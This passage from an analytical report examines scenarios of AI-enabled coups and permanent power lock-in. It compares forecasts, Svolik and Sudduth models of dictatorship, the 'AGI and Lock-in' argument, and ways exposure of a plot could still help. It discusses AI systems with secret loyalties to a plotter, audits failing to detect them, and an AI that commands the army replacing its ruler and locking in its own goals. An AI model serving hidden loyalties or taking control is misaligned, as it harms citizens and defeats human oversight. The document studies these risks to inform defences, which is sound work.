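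| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No plot | The government, which acts in time | Nothing, unless a committee member starts a plot | No seizure |
| Apex | Bias in the government's AI advice | Voters, president and Congress | Dependence on the advice, and public contentment | No seizure |

The scenarios differ more in how much warning they give than in the kind of AI involved. Secret loyalties and hacked robots both give a plotter control of machines, but an AI with a secret loyalty might have to go through years of development and purchasing first, while a hack could take a day. Defences that work only once a plot is exposed are therefore much more useful against secret loyalties.

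### A lower estimate for companies

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future at about 23%. Routes led only by the heads of AI companies account for about 8 percentage points of this, or roughly a third, which is a smaller share than most of these scenarios might suggest. The forecast appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that also published the scenarios by Davidson and colleagues.

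The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that whoever controls it can count on it to carry out their wishes. Nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures, which come partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model that is itself fed with finer-grained guesses.

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Companies acting alone have a harder task, nonplus argues, because their government can see them becoming too powerful and has the means to stop them. The 23% is not an estimate of covert AI power grabs, because an autocracy could overtake its rivals in public, and a dictator with unchecked power at home doesn't need to seize it.

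The 8% for company heads lies inside the AI Futures Project's range of 2% to 20%, so the figures barely conflict, and they measure slightly different things. The AI Futures Project estimates the chance that one chief executive becomes dictator if AI doesn't take over, while nonplus estimates the chance that a group of fewer than 25 controls the future if superintelligence arrives and does as it is told. They mainly disagree about whether a government that notices a company's growing power would do anything useful about it.

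In the OpenBrain story, the government intervenes but can't detect the AI's loyalty to the chief executive. It removes his formal authority, then gives his AI the whole country's computing power. In the break-up scenario, the government identifies the right danger but acts too slowly. Nonplus's argument is strongest when a company's power lies in things that officials can count, such as data centres and factories, and that police or soldiers can reach before the company is ready to fight.

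### Assumptions behind the disagreement

A lead of three to six months is enough for OpenBrain partly because AI is improving so quickly that capabilities change greatly in a few months. If progress continued at the pace of recent years, rivals' audits would have a better chance of success. The AI Futures Project accepts that one group would also find it harder to act against the government and the public if several companies were close together. According to Cotra, the leading companies were within a few months of one another in June 2026, a gap that could be seen as either a decisive lead or close competition. Even equal rivals might not detect a plot, since auditors often failed to catch a test model from its behaviour alone, even when they knew whom it served.

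Fast progress also leaves institutions less time to respond. Suppose exposure stops working six months after OpenBrain's chief executive plants the loyalty, and the government takes four of those months to set up its committee. The committee then has two months to find proof and act on it. If AI development took four times as long and the government moved at the same speed, the same committee would have 20 months and would be much more likely to succeed.

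The story's schedule was still possible in late 2026 but demanding, because it requires AI to do most of a leading company's software research by July 2027. In August 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, still under human supervision that a plotter would have to escape. A forecaster who expects the remaining share to take ten years should also expect governments to have far more practice at overseeing AI companies by then.

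Military automation matters most in the stories of Reeves and the president who hacks the army, because neither could act as described with human soldiers. The break-up scenario doesn't need robots in the state's army, but it does need factories that can produce a private army. OpenBrain's chief executive can win without either if Agent-5 is as persuasive as the story assumes. A reader who doubts both rapid military automation and AI persuasion should therefore worry less about company heads and comparatively more about presidents and officers who already command soldiers.

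The government's role may matter more than any of these. In five of the eight scenarios, the government brings advanced AI development under one project or agency before the finish line. This happens in the OpenBrain story, the slowdown ending, the executive coup, the Reeves story, and the story of the president who hacks the army. The official reason is usually national security. Centralisation can make oversight easier, as the slowdown ending suggests, but it also removes the rivals who could check the AI or replace it. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

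Nonplus's main reason for giving companies a low figure no longer applies once the government joins the plot. A chief executive allied with a president doesn't have to get past the police, and the president gets AI that the legislature can't match. But each could betray the other or keep evidence as insurance. The AI Futures Project notes that bringing more people into a plot leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, although powerful AI may make human allies unnecessary.

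The president in the OpenBrain story unknowingly helps the plot, so proof of it could still turn him against it, at least early in 2028. If he had joined knowingly, the proof would have to go to Congress, the courts or the army instead. They would need longer to act, and he could use his office to delay them, so the point of no return would probably come sooner.

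## From surviving exposure to permanent rule

Most of the published scenarios stop soon after the plotters win, so they don't cover how long the plotters would keep power. Seized power can survive exposure for decades and still end. In Portugal, a military coup in 1926 led to a dictatorship that did not hide who ruled, and its opponents failed to remove it for 48 years. On 25 April 1974, a group of mostly junior officers overthrew it in a day.

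Lock-in is much harder to achieve than surviving exposure, because the regime must also survive every later death, mutiny, strike and war. Every dictatorship so far has either ended or is too young to count as permanent. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which is a long time for a dictatorship, but many countries have lasted far longer. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years, although he had filled the courts with his appointees. A plot can therefore pass the point of no return and still produce a regime that falls within a generation.

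### How a ruler escapes the allies

Dictators depend on allies who command troops, run ministries or control money. Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models how some dictators stop depending on them. The dictator promises to share power, but no court will enforce the promise, so the allies' only protection is the threat of a coup. In each round of the model, the dictator can try to take a little more power, for example by giving a loyalist command of the palace guard. The allies see only an unreliable sign of whether this has happened before deciding whether to rebel. If they don't rebel, the dictator keeps any power gained, and a later rebellion is less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten to rebel, and "established" once they can't.

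Suppose a rebellion would have an 80% chance of success at first, and each power grab lowers it by 10 percentage points. The allies would lose as much by failing as they would gain by winning, so they rebel only if their chances are better than even. After three grabs their chance is 50%, and the dictator is established. If the allies have a 40% chance of noticing each grab in time, the dictator gets through all three unnoticed 22% of the time (0.6³). If AI staff carry out the grabs and the chance of noticing each one falls to 10%, this rises to 73% (0.9³). Proof that arrives after the third grab is too late, because even allies who believe it won't rebel at even odds.

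*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) attributes the dictator's success in this model to secrecy combined with promises that nobody can enforce. In *Institutions and Power-sharing in Dictatorships* (Boix and Svolik, 2009), parties and legislatures reduce the secrecy by making it easier for allies to see what the ruler is doing, but they restrain the ruler only while a rebellion is a credible threat. A committee that audits a ruler's AI would have the same weakness, because it could accurately report a secret loyalty to people who no longer had any way to respond.

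Records of how dictators lose office fit the model's emphasis on allies. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern, 2016) reports from Svolik's data that roughly two thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by non-constitutional means, and that regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. The median tenure was three and a half years, the mean was 7.2, and only about 10% of dictators reached 20 years. A small group of very long-serving rulers pulls up the mean, as one would expect if only a few dictators escape the threat of removal by their allies. But the same pattern could arise without any power grabs, because some rulers are more capable or luckier from the start.

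Secrecy may matter less than the model implies. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, points out that other insiders usually see a purge happen, and that rulers often want them to. Saddam Hussein, for example, had the names of officers suspected of disloyalty read out in front of their colleagues. Sudduth argues that rulers get away with this by striking when their rivals are temporarily too weak to stage a coup.

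In Sudduth's model, the rivals' chance of a successful coup is p₁ now and would be p₂ later, but a purge of size c cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The rivals tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than rebelling today, so c can be as large as p₂/p₁ − 1. If their chance is 20% now and would recover to 50%, the ruler can purge until the later chance is also 20%. If their chance is already 50% now, any purge gives them a reason to strike at once. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif made the mistake of purging a rival who was already strong when he dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in October 1999. The army arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

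Sudduth tested the idea on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Dictators who had just taken power in a coup were more likely to purge, because few officers were then willing to attempt another. An AI plotter could likewise act openly in a week when the legislature was in recess and the army was replacing its software. Exposing the plot that week would do little to stop it, but exposing it a month later would do more if the plotter had not yet acted.

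McGovern's criticism of Svolik bears more directly on AI. In Svolik's model, a dictator who purges an ally gains the ally's power, but McGovern thinks purges mostly destroy that power. For example, imprisoning a popular general doesn't win the general's admirers over to the dictator. Suppose a ruler has 40 units of power, the allies together have 60, and the ruler purges an ally who has 20. If that power disappears, the ruler and the remaining allies have 40 each. If it passes to the ruler, the ruler leads by 60 to 40. Control of a minister's AI agents could pass to the ruler with a change of password, so AI could make real power grabs work more like the ones in Svolik's model.

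### What has ended entrenched rule

Leaders who seized power illegally have often failed to keep it. According to *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, 158 of the 308 leaders (51%) who took office irregularly between 1945 and 2015 also lost it irregularly, compared with 14.5% of those who took office by regular means. Some of this gap must reflect the instability of the countries where irregular seizures tend to happen. Still, many of these rulers had survived full public knowledge of how they came to power and were removed for other reasons.

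Even past dictators who were never overthrown eventually died. Francisco Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until his death in November 1975. His chosen successor, King Juan Carlos, had sworn to uphold the regime's principles but backed reform instead, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. But a regime can outlive its founder. When illness disabled Portugal's António Salazar in 1968, Marcelo Caetano took over, and the dictatorship lasted six more years.

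Medical advances might let the ruler live much longer. AI systems could also keep following a dead ruler's instructions, so a successor like Juan Carlos would inherit the title but be unable to change course. But someone would still have to decide how the instructions applied to situations the ruler never imagined, and the heirs could fight over who was allowed to amend them.

Rulers who were forced from power have most often fallen because insiders defected. AI could reduce this risk more directly than any other, because a ruler who replaces officers and officials with obedient machines has fewer people left to defect. The remaining risk would come from anyone who can still change the machines' instructions, such as a few engineers, a co-conspirator or a relative with a password. They would be far fewer than the officers in an army, but each could do more damage.

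Mass refusal to work or obey helped bring down the Shah of Iran. By the end of December 1978, striking workers had stopped the country's oil exports. The Shah left in January, and the army declared itself neutral in February. In Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy together account for about a fifth of the forced exits of authoritarian leaders. A regime whose oilfields, power stations and police run on AI would lose much less from a strike. But people could still sabotage cables and machines, and foreign customers could refuse to buy what the machines produced.

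Foreign armies account for only about 5% of forced exits in the same data. Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in April 1979, after his army had invaded Tanzania. AI-designed weapons could make such an invasion too dangerous to attempt, but they could also give neighbours a much stronger reason to attack before the regime had finished building them.

These shares allow a rough estimate of how much AI would have to achieve. Suppose a ruler starts with a 10% yearly risk of forced removal, and AI eliminates every domestic threat, including assassination, but leaves the foreign threat unchanged. The yearly risk would fall to 0.5%, giving the ruler, or an AI acting for the ruler, an even chance of lasting about 140 years. An even chance of lasting 1,000 years would require a yearly risk below 0.07%. Total control at home would therefore produce a very long dictatorship, but not a permanent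 one while other countries could still defeat it.

### The argument that AI makes lock-in feasible

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed goals indefinitely and to build institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It doesn't claim that anyone will do this.

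Their argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information exactly. Human institutions lose their founders' aims because each generation interprets those aims differently. A digital institution could store a whole AI system that understood the aims and consult it whenever a new question came up. Suppose it keeps nine copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year, and repairs damaged copies annually from the undamaged majority. The chance that most of the copies fail in the same year is about 1 in 80 million, so the aims would have roughly a 99% chance of surviving a million years.

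Storage is the strongest part of the argument, but the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a faulty update or a successful hack had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting all nine copies at once, the goals would have only a 50% chance of lasting about 7,000 years. Exact copying also preserves any mistake in the original, whether the ruler described the goals badly or the AI learned something slightly different.

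Next, AI systems have to enforce the goals. They don't age, and if one drifts from its goals, its owners can restore a stored earlier version. The owners can also have several copies check one another's decisions. AI could fill every post in the police, the army and the administration, so the owners wouldn't have to persuade any officials. All this requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. The AI also has to keep learning, because a police force that never updated its methods would eventually lose to somebody who did. The stored version could approve each update, but only if it could understand a successor much more capable than itself.

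A ruler who relies on AI to enforce the rules must also decide whether to keep a way to change its instructions. If the ruler keeps one, a thief, an heir or a persuasive adviser might use it. If the ruler gives it up, the rules become harder to overturn, but they bind the ruler too. Many people who want unchecked power would presumably want to keep using it as they pleased, and might put off making anything irreversible until they were old or afraid.

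Even people who take lock-in seriously have doubted the case for it. The blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes names lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The technical support at the time consisted of informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller account of storage and enforcement, but said less about how one group would come to face no serious opponents.

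### One country among many

To account for opponents, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude only that their institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. Riedel's definition of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock in*, is similarly demanding. It requires a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, and that decision-maker's values must be stable.

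A covert AI power grab in one country doesn't meet this condition. The new ruler of the United States or China would still face other states with nuclear weapons, their own AI developers and control of some of the supplies needed to make AI chips. Those states might not attack, and a nuclear-armed regime could last a very long time if they left it alone. But it would have to keep deterring them through every change in their governments and in military technology. It would also have to keep up with their AI, which might be hard for a ruler who had dismissed or frightened away the best researchers.

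A regime could escape this position if its lead in AI grew fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century's technological progress in less than ten years. At that pace, a country one year ahead would have weapons and factories that would have taken its rivals a decade to match at the earlier rate of progress. But the lead might be temporary, so the regime would have to use it to gain control over its rivals before they caught up. That would probably require threats or open war, which would bring back many of the risks that secrecy had avoided.

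The regime could also extend its reach by selling foreign governments AI that is secretly loyal to it. This would take fewer resources than conquest and be easier to hide, but a single foreign audit could expose it. Alternatively, the regime could make a pact with other rulers. Suppose five governments control nearly all advanced AI, and each agrees to let shared systems put down any revolt against the others. Their citizens would no longer have a foreign power to turn to, even though none of the five had conquered anyone. Such a pact could meet the condition in *AGI and Lock-in* if the five rulers trusted the shared systems more than they distrusted one another.

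*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and between countries. Such measures make it more likely that somebody outside a country could still resist the winner of a coup there, though they don't stop the coup itself. They work best if governments adopt them early, since a country that already has most of the world's chips has little reason to share.

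### Betrayal and division among the rulers

The ruler has no sure way to verify that the AI is loyal. An AI that commanded the army and kept the only copy of the regime's goals could replace the ruler and lock in its own goals.

Partners in a plot may also turn on one another. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and others in which any group of partners can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do. A partnership between two people of unequal strength doesn't last, because the stronger removes the weaker. Three partners with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can be stable. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of those two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part. If there is a fourth partner with a strength of 10, the other three have a combined strength of 12 and can safely remove the fourth, because they are stable as a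 group of three. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this happened to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whose colleagues removed him after Stalin's death.

AI could upset such a balance quickly. If a new model raised the power of the strongest of the original three from 5 to 8, that person would outweigh the other two combined and could remove them both. The remaining ruler would have no human partners, so no further split could occur. Quarrels therefore help outsiders mainly while they last, when a losing partner might leak evidence, disable some of the machines or ask a foreign government for help.

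### What late exposure can still do

Evidence of the plot may still protect other countries even if it can't free the one where the plot succeeded. Suppose a regime has sold its AI to a dozen foreign governments, and a defector proves that the systems secretly serve its ruler. People at home already know they live under a dictatorship and can't do anything about it, but the foreign governments can still disconnect the systems, stop selling the regime chips, and check everything else they have bought for the same hidden loyalty.

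Suppose this proof lowers the chance of worldwide lock-in from 20% to 5%. Suppose also that a locked-in regime never falls, and that without lock-in there is a 30% chance that somebody eventually removes the regime. The proof then raises the chance that the regime falls from 24% (0.8 × 0.3) to 28.5% (0.95 × 0.3). This gain is just under the five percentage points suggested earlier as the threshold for the point of no return, so by this standard the plot has passed that point. But the proof also cuts the risk of permanent rule over everybody by three quarters, and a defector who gave up because it was too late to save one country would not have achieved that reduction.

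Old evidence can also become useful when circumstances change. In February 1956, nearly three years after Stalin died, Nikita Khrushchev described many of Stalin's crimes to a closed session of the Communist Party congress. Some delegates had known about the purges for years but could not have safely objected at the time. The speech discredited Stalin's methods and sped up the release of political prisoners, though it didn't end Communist rule. A copy of an AI system's training records, kept abroad, could become useful in a similar way if a ruler died or two partners fell out. It might show the successor's engineers which systems were still following the old ruler's orders.

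Publishing such records immediately can backfire, because a regime that expects foreign governments to disconnect its systems might use those systems first. The defector could warn the governments privately instead, but each one told would make a leak more likely, and any government left out would keep trusting systems that served the regime.
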